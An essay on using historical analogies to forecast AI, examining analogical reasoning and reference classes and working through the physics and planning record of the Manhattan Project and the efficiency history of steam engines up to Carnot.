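# Historical analogies for AI research: open publication, secrecy and the maturity of theory

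## How past technologies are used to forecast AI

A historical analogy uses the known course of a past technology to infer the course of a present one, based on features the two share. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) often use such analogies because AI itself has so little history to draw on. They want to know how fast the technology will advance, whether one country or company will get far ahead, and how long anyone can keep a discovery secret, questions that historians can already answer for earlier inventions.

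AI is most often compared to the atomic bomb. The United States built the bomb between 1942 and 1945 in the Manhattan Project, a secret crash programme in which the state concentrated people and money on one technical goal under a deadline. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, recounts how cryptography was a government field until academics took it up in the 1970s, to the dismay of the US National Security Agency. Steam power is discussed as part of the Industrial Revolution, which Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, treats as a guide to how AI will affect work and prices. Powered flight is the standard example of a machine that arrived after decades of failure and expert doubt. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, prefer to compare AI to the electrical grid, which private firms built piecemeal and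 governments later regulated.

Comparisons with past technologies are a small part of the imagery around AI. *AI is Like…*, an Institute for Law & AI catalogue by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists 55 analogies in five groups: what AI is (a brain, a black box), how it works (autocomplete on steroids), how people relate to it (a tool, a slave), what people can do with it, and what side-effects it has. Most of them imply no timeline; calling a chatbot a parrot, for example, implies nothing about AI in 2030. Only a handful, including nuclear weapons, electricity and the internal combustion engine, refer to technologies whose historical development is known, so only they can support a forecast based on that history.

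### The form of the inference

In an argument by analogy, a source S resembles a target T in certain known respects and has some further feature Q, so we conclude that T also has Q, or something like it (*Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013). The conclusion is never certain, and nobody has found a general rule for how strongly the premises support it. Counting similarities and subtracting differences fails because many of them have no bearing on Q.

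One of the encyclopedia's examples shows that counting similarities can be a poor way to judge an analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple life may exist on Mars. Mars is frozen today, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. Yet the argument is stronger for ancient Mars, because cold makes life harder in both places, and the difference in temperature therefore makes life on ancient Mars more likely.

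The philosopher Paul Bartha proposes a procedure for testing an analogy between a past case (the source) and a new one (the target). The forecaster first states what connected the shared features to the outcome in the source, then checks whether anything known about the target breaks that connection. Bartha calls such a break a critical disanalogy. An older test, by Mary Hesse, ruled out any analogy in which the target lacks an "essential" property of the source. But a property can be essential to one conclusion and irrelevant to another. For example, uranium is a metal, while an AI system is a file of numbers. That difference matters a great deal to whether inspectors could keep track of AI, but hardly at all to whether researchers will heed early warnings. A disanalogy is therefore a difference that weakens the inference because the past outcome depended on it.

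### Six and a half years

News of nuclear fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus, became public in January 1939. The first atomic bomb exploded in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, six and a half years later. Suppose someone argues that AI has had its own fission moment, and that a system of comparable consequence will follow in about the same time. The number carries over only if AI also has the things on which the interval depended:

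- A starting event. Nobody disputes the date of fission. For AI one could pick the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in June 2017, or GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, or the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Adding six and a half years gives December 2023, November 2026 or May 2029. Most of the forecast is in the choice of start.
- A finishing line. A bomb explodes or it doesn't. The usual goal for AI is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people at every kind of mental task, and researchers have no agreed test for it.
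- Theory good enough to divide up the remaining work. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, suppose that the US government had put 40% of national income into military nuclear physics in 1932. It would probably still have had no bomb by 1935, since nobody could yet have said what to spend the money on.
- A sponsor in a hurry. The American effort spent about $15 million in three years under a badly run committee, and then $1.8 billion in the next three, according to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. The same physics under different politics would have given a different interval.
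- A bottleneck of similar size. Separating the usable form of uranium from the rest took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget. If AI has no step as slow as that, the difference points to a shorter interval, just as warmth on ancient Mars points towards life.

Development time varied even within the nuclear case. The Soviet Union started from the same public news and had spies inside the American project, but took about ten years to test its first bomb, in 1949. By Ord's count, all five major powers of the Second World War attempted a bomb, and the figure of six and a half years comes from the American programme, which finished first.

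### Forecasting, drawing lessons and persuading

Using a past technology to forecast AI requires assuming that the outcome will be the same. Other uses of analogy require weaker assumptions. Vermeer, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering to find out which rules worked and why. None of the four is a perfect match, and the lessons are conditional, so Vermeer doesn't need to predict which kind of AI will arrive. If AI is dangerous, expensive and dependent on physical equipment that inspectors can monitor, international controls like those for nuclear technology may suit it. If it poses little risk, light regulation like that of the early internet may be enough.

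Historical analogies are also used to persuade. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress start a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. The phrase conveys how much to spend and how urgently, but it also implies that the spending will work, which needs an argument. Thórisson, in *Laughable Madness*, replied that science had yet to answer countless questions about how human intelligence works, so extra money could not force AGI into existence. Martin and Halina object more generally that such comparisons draw their authority from a famous success.

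In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are unusually open about choosing an analogy for its emphasis. They write that comparisons with electricity or the printing press "fail to emphasize the grave national security implications of AI", and they find comparisons with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies more productive. That is a reason to use the comparison when briefing a minister, but it isn't evidence that AI will develop as nuclear weapons did. It is also uncertain how much such framing changes people's views. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "virus" leaned more towards public-health measures than those who read about it as a "beast", though a majority in both groups still favoured tougher policing.

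*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the fullest survey of how scholars use the nuclear comparison. Hatz searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work, then checked the reference lists. The survey covers 43 pieces that are mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear history or theory. Hatz excluded works that barely engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or only proposed that existing treaties cover AI weapons. The 43 pieces fall into four problem areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and safety regulation within a country.

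Critics of nuclear-inspired proposals usually object that AI is too different from nuclear technology, because it is software with uses throughout the economy and private companies lead its development. Hatz accepts these differences but replies that several uses of the analogy don't require a close match. One use is to borrow concepts from nuclear strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter each other by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. Another use is to learn from past failures. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it looked like a way to lock in American dominance, and an AI treaty with the same flaw could be rejected for the same reason. Bold proposals for AI are also easier to discuss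 because statesmen once debated a plan like Baruch's.

This seems right, within limits. Hatz describes how authors use the comparison but does not test whether their advice is good, and the selection rules mostly excluded anyone who had studied the nuclear case and found nothing to recommend. Forecasting is also not on the list of uses that work without close similarity, so the defence supports using the 1940s as a source of ideas but not to predict a date.

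### One case or many

Hatz also repeats a warning from several of the 43 works that the nuclear age happened only once, and nobody can rerun it to see what else might have followed. The problem gets worse when people choose their one case knowing how it ended. The Manhattan Project comes to mind because it succeeded, while few people remember the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 pursuing something like AGI. Levin and Maas mention it in a footnote as a project whose sponsors wrongly believed the basic science was ready. McGowan (2019), in *Was the Manhattan Project a Fluke?*, argues that the many later "new Manhattan Projects" mostly failed.

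A common way to forecast a new case is to use a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and look at how often each outcome occurred. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked a team designing a school curriculum how long the job would take, and their estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked an experienced member to think of comparable teams. The member recalled that about 40% of them had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team ended up taking eight years.

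*Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) tested whether using analogies systematically improves forecasts. Experts read descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover, and chose the outcome of each from a short list. Experts using unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, against 28% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 46% when experts listed their analogies and rated each for similarity, and the researchers then based the forecast on the closest one. It reached 60% among experts who had thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest, though those experts may have known more to begin with. The researchers suspect that people without such a procedure find one analogy that supports their view and stop looking, a habit that is easy to recognise in discussions of AI. Each conflict had only a handful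 of possible outcomes, so the percentages are weak evidence about forecasts of technologies that take decades to develop.

It is hard to decide what belongs in a reference class. In 2021 Tom Davidson of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy used classes of past technologies to estimate when AGI would arrive. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that the method treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success after n straight failures at 1/(n + 2). Applied to AI, this gives an absurd 50% chance of AGI in the first year. Davidson's version lets the forecaster choose the first-year chance, f. In the simplest form, the chance after n failed years becomes 1/(1/f + n).

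After 64 failed years, roughly 1956 to 2019, the chance of success in the next year is about 0.6% if f is 1 in 100 and about 0.09% if f is 1 in 1,000. The track record is the same in both calculations, so the whole difference comes from f, which depends on a judgement about which past technologies AI resembles. In the discussion under *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the same explainer on LessWrong, one reader called the approach useless because nobody can say what a "first trial" at AGI would be. I think most forecasters would call that too harsh, because the method at least shows which part of the estimate is a guess.

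A single case can still refute a claim that something never happens. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and twelve years later that position was untenable. A single case can also suggest what to look for. Ord offers the history of the atomic bomb for this purpose, as an account of "another traveller's journey in a nearby land".

### Openness, organisation and theory

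Critics of comparisons between AI and past technologies focus on three features, because the speed and secrecy of past projects plausibly depended on them. The first is openness, or how freely researchers make methods and results public. The second is organisation, or who pays for the work and directs it, whether one government under a deadline or many competing companies and universities. The third is maturity of theory, or how well theory predicts, before anyone builds a design, whether it will work, what it will cost and how it will behave. Levin and Maas grant that AI differed from the wartime bomb project in its open culture and immature science, but add that these differences "need not remain true forever".

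An AI model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The numbers inside it are its weights, and GPT-3 had 175 billion of them. Computers set the weights through training. They run the model on huge quantities of text or other data, measure how far its outputs are from the right ones, adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. Computing power, or "compute", is the capacity to do this arithmetic, and it comes from specialised chips. Levin and Maas cite an estimate that the computing for GPT-3 cost $12 million. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability.

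An AI company can be open in different ways. It can publish a method, describing the design and training in enough detail for outsiders to check the work and build on it, though a rival would still need the data, chips and staff to train its own model. It can release the weights, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run and modify the model. The release need not include the data or the training method, so the people who download the model may be unable to make another. Or the company can disclose facts about the model, such as its safety test results, which help outsiders judge it but don't give them much to build on.

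In the spring of 1939, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published its measurements of the neutrons that fission releases, over the objections of the physicist Leo Szilard. This was comparable to publishing an AI method, but nuclear physics had nothing comparable to releasing a model's weights. Hatz notes this gap in the comparison between chips and uranium, since hardware controls do much less once anyone can copy a finished model.

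## What physicists could calculate before the atomic bomb existed

The neutrons that Joliot-Curie's team measured in 1939 mattered because they could split more uranium. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus in two, the nucleus releases two or three new neutrons, and each of those may split another nucleus. Physicists describe this chain reaction with k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes. If the first fission is generation 0, generation n contains k^n fissions. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

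If each fission causes two more (k = 2), the first 80 generations contain 2^80 − 1 fissions, or about 1.2 × 10^24. That many atoms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily, weigh about 470 grams, and splitting them releases as much energy as 9,000 tons of TNT. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* estimated that a neutron takes 2.6 billionths of a second to cause the next fission, so 80 generations would take about 0.2 microseconds. Modern data put the time per generation nearer ten billionths of a second, which makes the total about 0.8 microseconds.

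Half of those fissions happen in the last generation and 99.9% in the last ten, so almost all the energy comes out in the final tenth of a microsecond. The heat blows the uranium apart while the reaction is still growing. Once the metal has expanded enough, so many neutrons escape that k falls below 1. The Hiroshima bomb split only a little over 1% of its uranium-235.

Enrico Fermi's reactor, which first ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942, used a chain reaction with k barely above 1. If k is 1.001, 80 generations turn 1,000 fissions into 1,083. Fermi could also approach the critical point gradually. As workers stacked up graphite and uranium, the team measured the pile's neutron output and extrapolated to the size at which k would reach 1, so they knew roughly how the reactor would behave before they ran it. Bomb designers couldn't approach an explosion gradually, because a piece of uranium-235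 below a certain size doesn't explode at all, so they had to rely on their calculations for much longer.

### How much uranium a bomb needs

Neutrons escape through the surface of a lump of uranium, while fissions happen throughout its volume. Volume grows faster than surface as the lump gets bigger, so above a certain size, the critical mass, the reaction makes more neutrons than it loses. Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's bomb laboratory, used a formula for this that Mark Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, reproduces. For a bare sphere, the critical radius is

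R = (π/√3) × √(F × T / (ν − 1)) ÷ (1 + 0.9(ν − 1) × T/F)

F is the average distance a neutron travels before causing a fission, T is the average distance it travels before a collision absorbs it or knocks it well off course, and ν is the average number of neutrons each fission releases. Modern values are about 17 cm for F, 4 cm for T and 2.6 for ν. With these values, the wartime formula gives a radius of a little under 9 cm and a mass of about 55 kg. The best computer simulations give 46 kg, so the formula overestimates the mass by only about 20%.

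The formula's inputs were much less reliable. F and T depend on cross-sections. A cross-section is the effective target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron, measured in barns (one barn is 10^-24 square centimetres). Doubling the fission cross-section halves F. Physicists could get these values only from experiments, and in 1939 nobody had any pure uranium-235 to experiment on.

The French physicist Francis Perrin published the first numerical estimate of a critical mass in May 1939. It was 44 US tons, or 13 with a surrounding layer to reflect neutrons back. According to Reed, in *Francis Perrin's 1939 Analysis of Uranium Criticality*, Perrin's calculation was for an oxide of natural uranium, which is only 0.7% uranium-235, though Ord presents the figures as being for uranium-235 itself. Ten months later, Frisch and Peierls estimated a "pound or two". Most of the drop came from the change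 of material, because their calculation was for uranium-235.

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls were refugees from Nazism working in Birmingham. The American Physical Society's *Rudolf Peierls’ 1939 Analysis of Critical Conditions in Neutron Multiplication* explains that Peierls had derived a critical-mass formula in 1939 but put no numbers into it because he had no reliable ones. In February 1940 Frisch suggested applying it to uranium-235 alone. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) describes Frisch writing the resulting critical mass, about 600 grams, in large letters with a bold frame round it, and the two men staring at each other.

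Frisch and Peierls had no measurement of how uranium-235 responds to fast neutrons, so they assumed that almost every collision would cause a fission. That gave a cross-section of 10 barns. The real value is about 1.2 barns, and the error made their estimate of the critical mass more than 70 times too small. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) judges their analysis "fundamentally sound", which is fair because their reasoning remained valid when better numbers replaced the guess.

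Merle Tuve's group in Washington had already published fast-neutron measurements on natural uranium in 1939 that implied a better figure for uranium-235, about 0.4 barns. James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, noticed that the two figures conflicted. He suspected that Tuve's was too low, because it was so much smaller than the physical size of the nucleus, and he started new measurements in Liverpool. The true value did lie between the two figures, as he thought.

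Mark Chadwick has collected the inputs and results of the main wartime estimates, including those of the MAUD Committee, which the British government set up in 1940 in response to the memorandum.

| Date | Estimate | Fission cross-section assumed (barns) | Critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 10 | 0.6 |
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee, most likely case | 2 | 9 |
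| July 1941 | MAUD Committee, pessimistic case | 1.5 | 43 |
| April 1943 | Robert Oppenheimer, Los Alamos | 1.5 | 60 |
| 1943 | Hans Bethe, Los Alamos | 1.6 | 83 |
| 2018 | Modern nuclear data | 1.24 | 46 |

Some of the better agreement was luck, because the Los Alamos physicists began with a fission cross-section that was too high and a neutron count that was too low, and the two errors partly cancelled. Putting Oppenheimer's inputs into the formula gives 77 kg, not the 60 kg he quoted.

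The decision to build a bomb didn't depend on knowing the critical mass accurately. In November 1941 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences (1941) put it between 2 and 100 kg. The existing measurements could imply a cross-section of either 3 barns or 0.5, and the committee wanted a sample of separated uranium-235 to determine which was right. Yet it called the bomb "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". An aeroplane could carry even 100 kg, and a bigger bomb would do more damage.

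An estimate in tons would have changed the decision. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939–1945* (2016) reports that Heisenberg gave colleagues in Germany estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb that ranged from ten kilograms to several tons. When news of Hiroshima reached the captured German physicists in August 1945, Heisenberg doubted it because he couldn't imagine the Americans obtaining two tons of uranium-235. Otto Hahn, the chemist who had discovered fission, asked him why he used to say that 50 kg was enough. Heisenberg knew the relevant physics as well as anyone in Birmingham, but he had apparently never calculated the figure carefully.

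### The MAUD report: yield, cost and date

The MAUD Committee's report, *Use of Uranium for a Bomb* (1941), is the best single record of what theory could predict four years before the first atomic bomb. The committee proposed a bomb that would contain about 25 pounds (11 kg) of uranium-235 and do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT. Ord rounds the weight to 10 kg and gives the predicted energy as about 3,600 tons of TNT, which is higher than the damage figure because not all of a bomb's energy does damage.

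The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kg of uranium, about 80% of it uranium-235, and released energy equivalent to about 13,000 tons of TNT. The committee's estimates were too low by a factor of nearly four for energy and five or six for uranium, though the designers used more than twice the minimum uranium their bomb required. The committee's estimate of the energy released per kilogram of uranium-235 was much closer, at about 330 tons of TNT compared with an actual figure of roughly 250.

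Its cost estimate was far worse. The committee expected a plant producing 1 kg of uranium-235 a day to cost £5 million, or $20 million at the wartime exchange rate. The American uranium plants cost at least $870 million, more than 40 times as much, for almost the same output. By the end of the war they were making enough uranium-235 for one Hiroshima-type bomb every two months, or about 0.85 kg a day.

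Ord finds an even larger gap in running costs, which came to about $97 million per bomb against a forecast of $1.4 million, or 70 times as much. Here the size of the bomb does explain a good deal. Per kilogram of uranium-235 the overrun was closer to thirteenfold. (Ord has the British plant making ten bombs a year, whereas the committee's own figure was three a month.)

The committee members knew they had reached the limit of laboratory work. They were confident that they could separate uranium-235 by pumping a uranium gas through very fine gauze. The chemical engineering did not appear "unduly difficult" to them, and they expected finer gauzes to lower the price. Physicists could show that a light molecule passes through a barrier slightly faster than a heavy one, but they couldn't work out the price of thousands of pumps and barriers that nobody had yet manufactured.

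The forecasts of timing were better. Imperial Chemical Industries, the British firm that the committee consulted, thought the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943 if nothing unforeseen went wrong, which was about a year and a half too early. In November 1941, the American academy committee correctly predicted three or four years, although it underestimated the cost of the separation plant at $50–100 million. The Americans kept to the schedule partly because they could spend more when a step turned out harder than expected. A project with a fixed budget and equally good physics would probably have missed its date by years.

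### Steps joined by "and" and "or"

Ord draws the whole job as a diagram of prerequisites. Some steps are joined by "and", meaning that a country needed all of them, and others by "or", meaning that any one would do. Every country needed the basic concepts (fission and the chain reaction), a major political commitment, and at least one of two kinds of bomb:

- A uranium-235 bomb required the idea of using fast neutrons, a supply of natural uranium, a way to separate out the uranium-235, and a gun-type design, which fires one piece of uranium into another. Centrifuges, electromagnets or gas diffusion could each do the separating.
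- A plutonium bomb required the idea of using plutonium, an artificial element that forms in reactors when the common form of uranium absorbs neutrons. It also required natural uranium, an efficient reactor layout, graphite or heavy water to slow the reactor's neutrons, a chemical plant to extract the plutonium, and an implosion design, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium inwards.

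A project's chance of success depends on whether it needs every step to work or only one of several methods. If it needs five independent steps and each has a 90% chance of working, the whole project has a 59% chance. If it needs just one of three independent methods and each has a 50% chance, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one works. The Americans improved their odds in this way by developing several separation methods and both kinds of bomb at once.

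Ord grades each step from easy (almost every major power could do it in under a year) to extreme (many years of worldwide research, or the largest industrial project ever). He based the grades on how long the steps took and how many countries failed at them, so nobody could have assigned them in 1939. The diagram also leaves out the order of the work and looser connections, such as how much reactor experiments taught physicists about uranium. One can use it to judge a theory by asking how much of the diagram people could have filled in at a given date. By July 1941 the British could trace a complete route through uranium-235, with known physics at every step, but not one through plutonium, which American chemists had isolated only a few months earlier.

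Ord also divides the work into insight, the sudden progress that a few very talented people can make, and grind, the steady progress that money and ordinary labour can buy. Separating uranium was mostly grind, while implosion needed much more insight. Scientific work took only about 8% of the Manhattan Project's budget, but Ord thinks this share understates its difficulty, because no country could have found many more first-rate physicists during the war at any price.

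Laborious work is easier to forecast than new ideas, at least in principle. Planners who know what one isotope-separation unit does can work out how many they need, and if they underestimate the cost, they can spend more. They have no similar way to estimate how long a new idea will take.

### Easy steps that went wrong

Several of the worst mistakes were on steps that weren't especially hard. For two years the American programme assumed that a uranium bomb would use slow neutrons, which nuclei absorb more readily. Frisch and Peierls had explained in one paragraph why that fails. A slow neutron takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to reach its next nucleus, and within that time the hot uranium bursts its container and expands until the neutrons escape. The explosion would not be much larger than one from ordinary explosives. The Americans learned this from the British in 1941. The evidence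 suggests that the Germans never considered a fast-neutron bomb, though Soviet physicists worked out the idea for themselves.

German and British teams also misjudged graphite. Both measured how well it slows neutrons without absorbing them and got a poor result, perhaps because their samples were impure. The Americans later corrected the British, but Fermi's correct measurements stayed unpublished at Szilard's urging, and the Germans never found their error. The Germans relied instead on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord points out that the measurement shouldn't have been very hard, but once a team had rejected graphite, it had little reason to try again.

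Soviet physicists measured graphite correctly but missed the reactor it made possible, because they considered only an even mixture of uranium and graphite, which won't sustain a reaction with natural uranium. Szilard had thought of a better layout in July 1939, with lumps of uranium spaced in a lattice through the graphite. The Soviet team found this layout almost at once in 1943, after spies reported that American and British reactors would run on natural uranium.

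Engineers made the opposite error with centrifuges, giving up a good method too soon. In November 1941 the academy committee listed centrifuges as one of two separation methods that seemed "definitely adequate". By the end of 1942 the Americans had cut the work back to limited research, and they never used centrifuges in the wartime plants. After the war, small teams made centrifuges about 50 times more efficient than the other methods, using fairly minor innovations and existing engineering techniques.

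These mistakes show that a mature theory does not guarantee correct answers. Nuclear physics in 1940 was good enough to answer all of these questions except perhaps the one about centrifuges, which was more a matter of engineering. But somebody still had to ask each question and check the answer, and five national programmes working from much the same published physics checked different things.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

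People worried about runaway nuclear reactions long before they had a theory for calculating the odds of one. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, record Rutherford joking in 1903 that the right detonator might turn the whole globe into helium. In 1922 the chemist and physicist Francis Aston raised the possibility that fusing hydrogen could detonate all the water on Earth, but dismissed it as too unlikely to take seriously.

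In the summer of 1942, a group of physicists under Oppenheimer was considering whether a fission bomb could set off a much larger fusion explosion, in which light nuclei join together. Edward Teller realised that the same heat might start fusion in nitrogen in the air or hydrogen in the sea. If that reaction sustained itself, the first test could burn the whole planet.

For such a fire to spread, fusion would have to heat the surrounding gas faster than the gas lost energy, chiefly as radiation. Physicists could estimate both rates without a test explosion. They could also choose assumptions that favoured ignition. If the reaction died out even under those assumptions, it would die out in reality. Teller's first assumptions were cautious in this way and made a catastrophe look possible. Further calculations convinced him and the rest of the group that it was not possible.

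This was an impressive use of theory, and a forecaster would like an equivalent for other dangerous technologies. The physicists only needed to show that energy losses would always exceed the energy produced, and they could do that without knowing how large the bomb would be to within a factor of two.

Ord is less sure that the physicists managed the risk well. Wartime secrecy kept outsiders from checking the work, and the people doing it were eager for the bomb to go ahead. Ord's best evidence is the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which a US fusion bomb with a predicted yield of 5 million tons of TNT released three times that. The Los Alamos designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing. They had spent longer on that calculation than the 1942 group had spent on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and they knew more about fusion.

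The comparison isn't exact, because the Bravo designers wanted the most likely yield, while the 1942 group wanted an upper limit and could leave a margin for error. But a margin only covers the reactions that people include in the calculation, and the Bravo designers had left out an important one. Ord argues that a risk to everyone on Earth called for less than a 1% chance of a major error, and suggests that a separate team should have tried to prove the bomb unsafe. That seems reasonable, and such a team would have needed very few resources.

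In Germany, the equivalent question remained unresolved. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, later recalled that he asked Heisenberg whether a fission reaction could run out of control and got no final answer.

### What physicists knew in December 1942

Levin and Maas argued that in 1932 nobody could yet have said what to spend the money on. Ten years later planners could, but they knew much more about whether the bomb would work than about what it would cost or how to build it. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, described the situation to the vice-president, the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (Bush, 1942). He wrote that competent physicists put the chance that uranium-235 would explode at 95% or better. They saw no way to be more certain without collecting a critical mass, which they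 then estimated at about 13 kg, and testing it.

Bush thought the whole programme would cost about $400 million, but warned that "many completely unknown factors" prevented even an approximate figure. It ended up costing more than four times as much. One reason was that the estimate of the uranium needed for each bomb kept rising. In June the planners had expected a bomb to need 5–10 kg. By December they had raised that to 25 kg for an efficient explosion, which required larger plants. Bush's forecast of the date was good, though. He saw an extremely small chance of regular production before June 1944 and a good chance by the middle of 1945.

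The design was still largely undecided. Bush had hoped to narrow four production methods to one or two by the end of the year, but thought it unsafe to go below three. His engineering reviewers doubted that the electromagnetic method was practical at its existing capacity, because it would need at least 22,000 separating cells to make 1 kg a day. The plant that used it later took about a quarter of the Manhattan Project's budget. Bush also warned that plutonium might not explode. He said nobody could be confident either way without half a kilogram of it, and chemists had so far purified only a few millionths of a gram.

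Plutonium turned out to be explosive, but not in the bomb that the designers had planned. Some of the plutonium-239 in a reactor absorbs an extra neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which often splits spontaneously and releases stray neutrons. In a gun-type bomb, those neutrons would start the chain reaction before the two pieces had fully come together, and the bomb would fizzle. Physicists already understood this danger in general. The National Academy of Sciences committee had worried in 1941 about spontaneous fission in uranium, and had calculated that in the worst case the parts of a large bomb would have only about a hundred-thousandth of a second to meet. But physicists didn't know the rate of spontaneous fission in plutonium from a reactor, and they couldn't measure it until a reactor had made some.

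The measurements in 1944 ruled out the plutonium gun, because no gun could fire the pieces together fast enough and no practical process could remove the plutonium-240. Los Alamos had to turn to implosion, which a few people there had already begun to explore. Ord suspects that physicists might well have abandoned plutonium, the cheaper of the two routes to a bomb, if they had foreseen the problem at the start.

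## Steam engines, aircraft and the wider record of sudden advances

Physicists had most of the theory of the atomic bomb before anyone tried to build one, whereas the steam engine came before its theory. Thomas Newcomen's first engine was pumping water out of an English coal mine in 1712, and engineers improved on it for more than a century before anyone could explain what limited the work they got from a ton of coal.

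### Steam engines before thermodynamics

In a Newcomen engine, steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure drove the piston into the partial vacuum. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018) puts the early engines' coal consumption at 45 pounds per horsepower-hour. Operators gradually reduced this to 30 pounds through small adjustments.

The engineer John Smeaton was more systematic. The Institution of Civil Engineers' *Smeaton vs Watt race to improve the steam engine* describes how he built an experimental engine at his home in Leeds and ran 130 tests on it, changing one factor at a time. These factors included the valve timing, the load on the piston and the shape of the water nozzle. By 1772 he had reached 17.6 pounds without using any new principle.

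James Watt saw that the cold water also cooled the cylinder, so each new charge of steam had to heat it again. His engines condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder stayed hot. According to *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine*, Smeaton judged that Watt's engines did twice as much work per bushel of coal as his own improved engines.

The next large fuel savings came in Cornwall, where coal was expensive. From 1811 the mine owners paid for a monthly report on how much water each engine lifted per bushel of coal, so engineers could see whose changes had worked. The engineers used steam at higher pressure and let it expand further before condensing it.

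| Engine | Date | Pounds of coal per horsepower-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Early Newcomen engines | from 1712 | 45 |
| Newcomen engine with Smeaton's improvements | 1772 | 17.6 |
| Watt's engine | from 1776 | about 8 |
| Cornish engine at the United Mines, in regular work | 1840 | 1.9 |
| Cornish engine at Fowey Consols, on trial | 1845 | 1.5 |
| Typical ocean steamship | 1860s | 5 |
| Best marine engines | about 1890 | 1.5 |

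The marine figures come from *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023). The Cornish figures are converted from data used in an 1849 paper by the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, which is reprinted in the 1897 edition of *Reflections on the motive power of heat*.

The lack of a theory did not stall progress in steam engines. Over 130 years, the best engines became about thirty times more fuel-efficient before thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, existed. The efficiency measured in the 1845 trial of the Fowey Consols engine may have been too high, but the engine at the United Mines sustained its performance for several months.

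Bad theory did slow engineers down. Arthur Woolf, who built engines with two cylinders, believed that steam at 20 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure would expand to 20 times its volume before its pressure fell to that of the air. The true figure is a little over two. So Woolf made his first high-pressure cylinder far too small, and when the engine failed, he searched the pistons for a leak that didn't exist.

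In 1838 another engineer, G. H. Palmer, calculated from the accepted theory of heat that no steam engine could lift more than 44 million pounds of water one foot per bushel of coal. He concluded that the Cornish reports must be exaggerated. Seven years later the Fowey Consols trial reached 125 million.

### Carnot's limit

Sadi Carnot, a French army officer, wanted to know whether there was any limit to how good an engine could get. In *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* (1824), he complained that the theory of steam engines was "very little understood" and that attempts to improve them were "still directed almost by chance".

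Carnot compared a steam engine to a water wheel. Water does work by falling from a higher level to a lower one, and heat does work by passing from a hot boiler to a cold condenser. He imagined a perfect engine that could run backwards, using work to carry the same heat back to the boiler. If another engine got more work out of that heat, part of its work could drive the perfect engine backwards and return the heat to the boiler. The rest would be left over, and the process could repeat forever. Since perpetual motion is impossible, no engine can get more work from the same heat than the perfect one, whatever fluid it uses. The maximum work from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures.

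This conclusion was right, although Carnot wrongly assumed that heat was an indestructible fluid and that the condenser received as much of it as the boiler gave out. The mistake led to errors in his numbers. He estimated that burning a kilogram of carbon could raise at most 3,920 tonnes of water by one metre, twenty times what the best engines of the day achieved. All the energy released by burning that kilogram would raise only about 3,000 tonnes by the same height.

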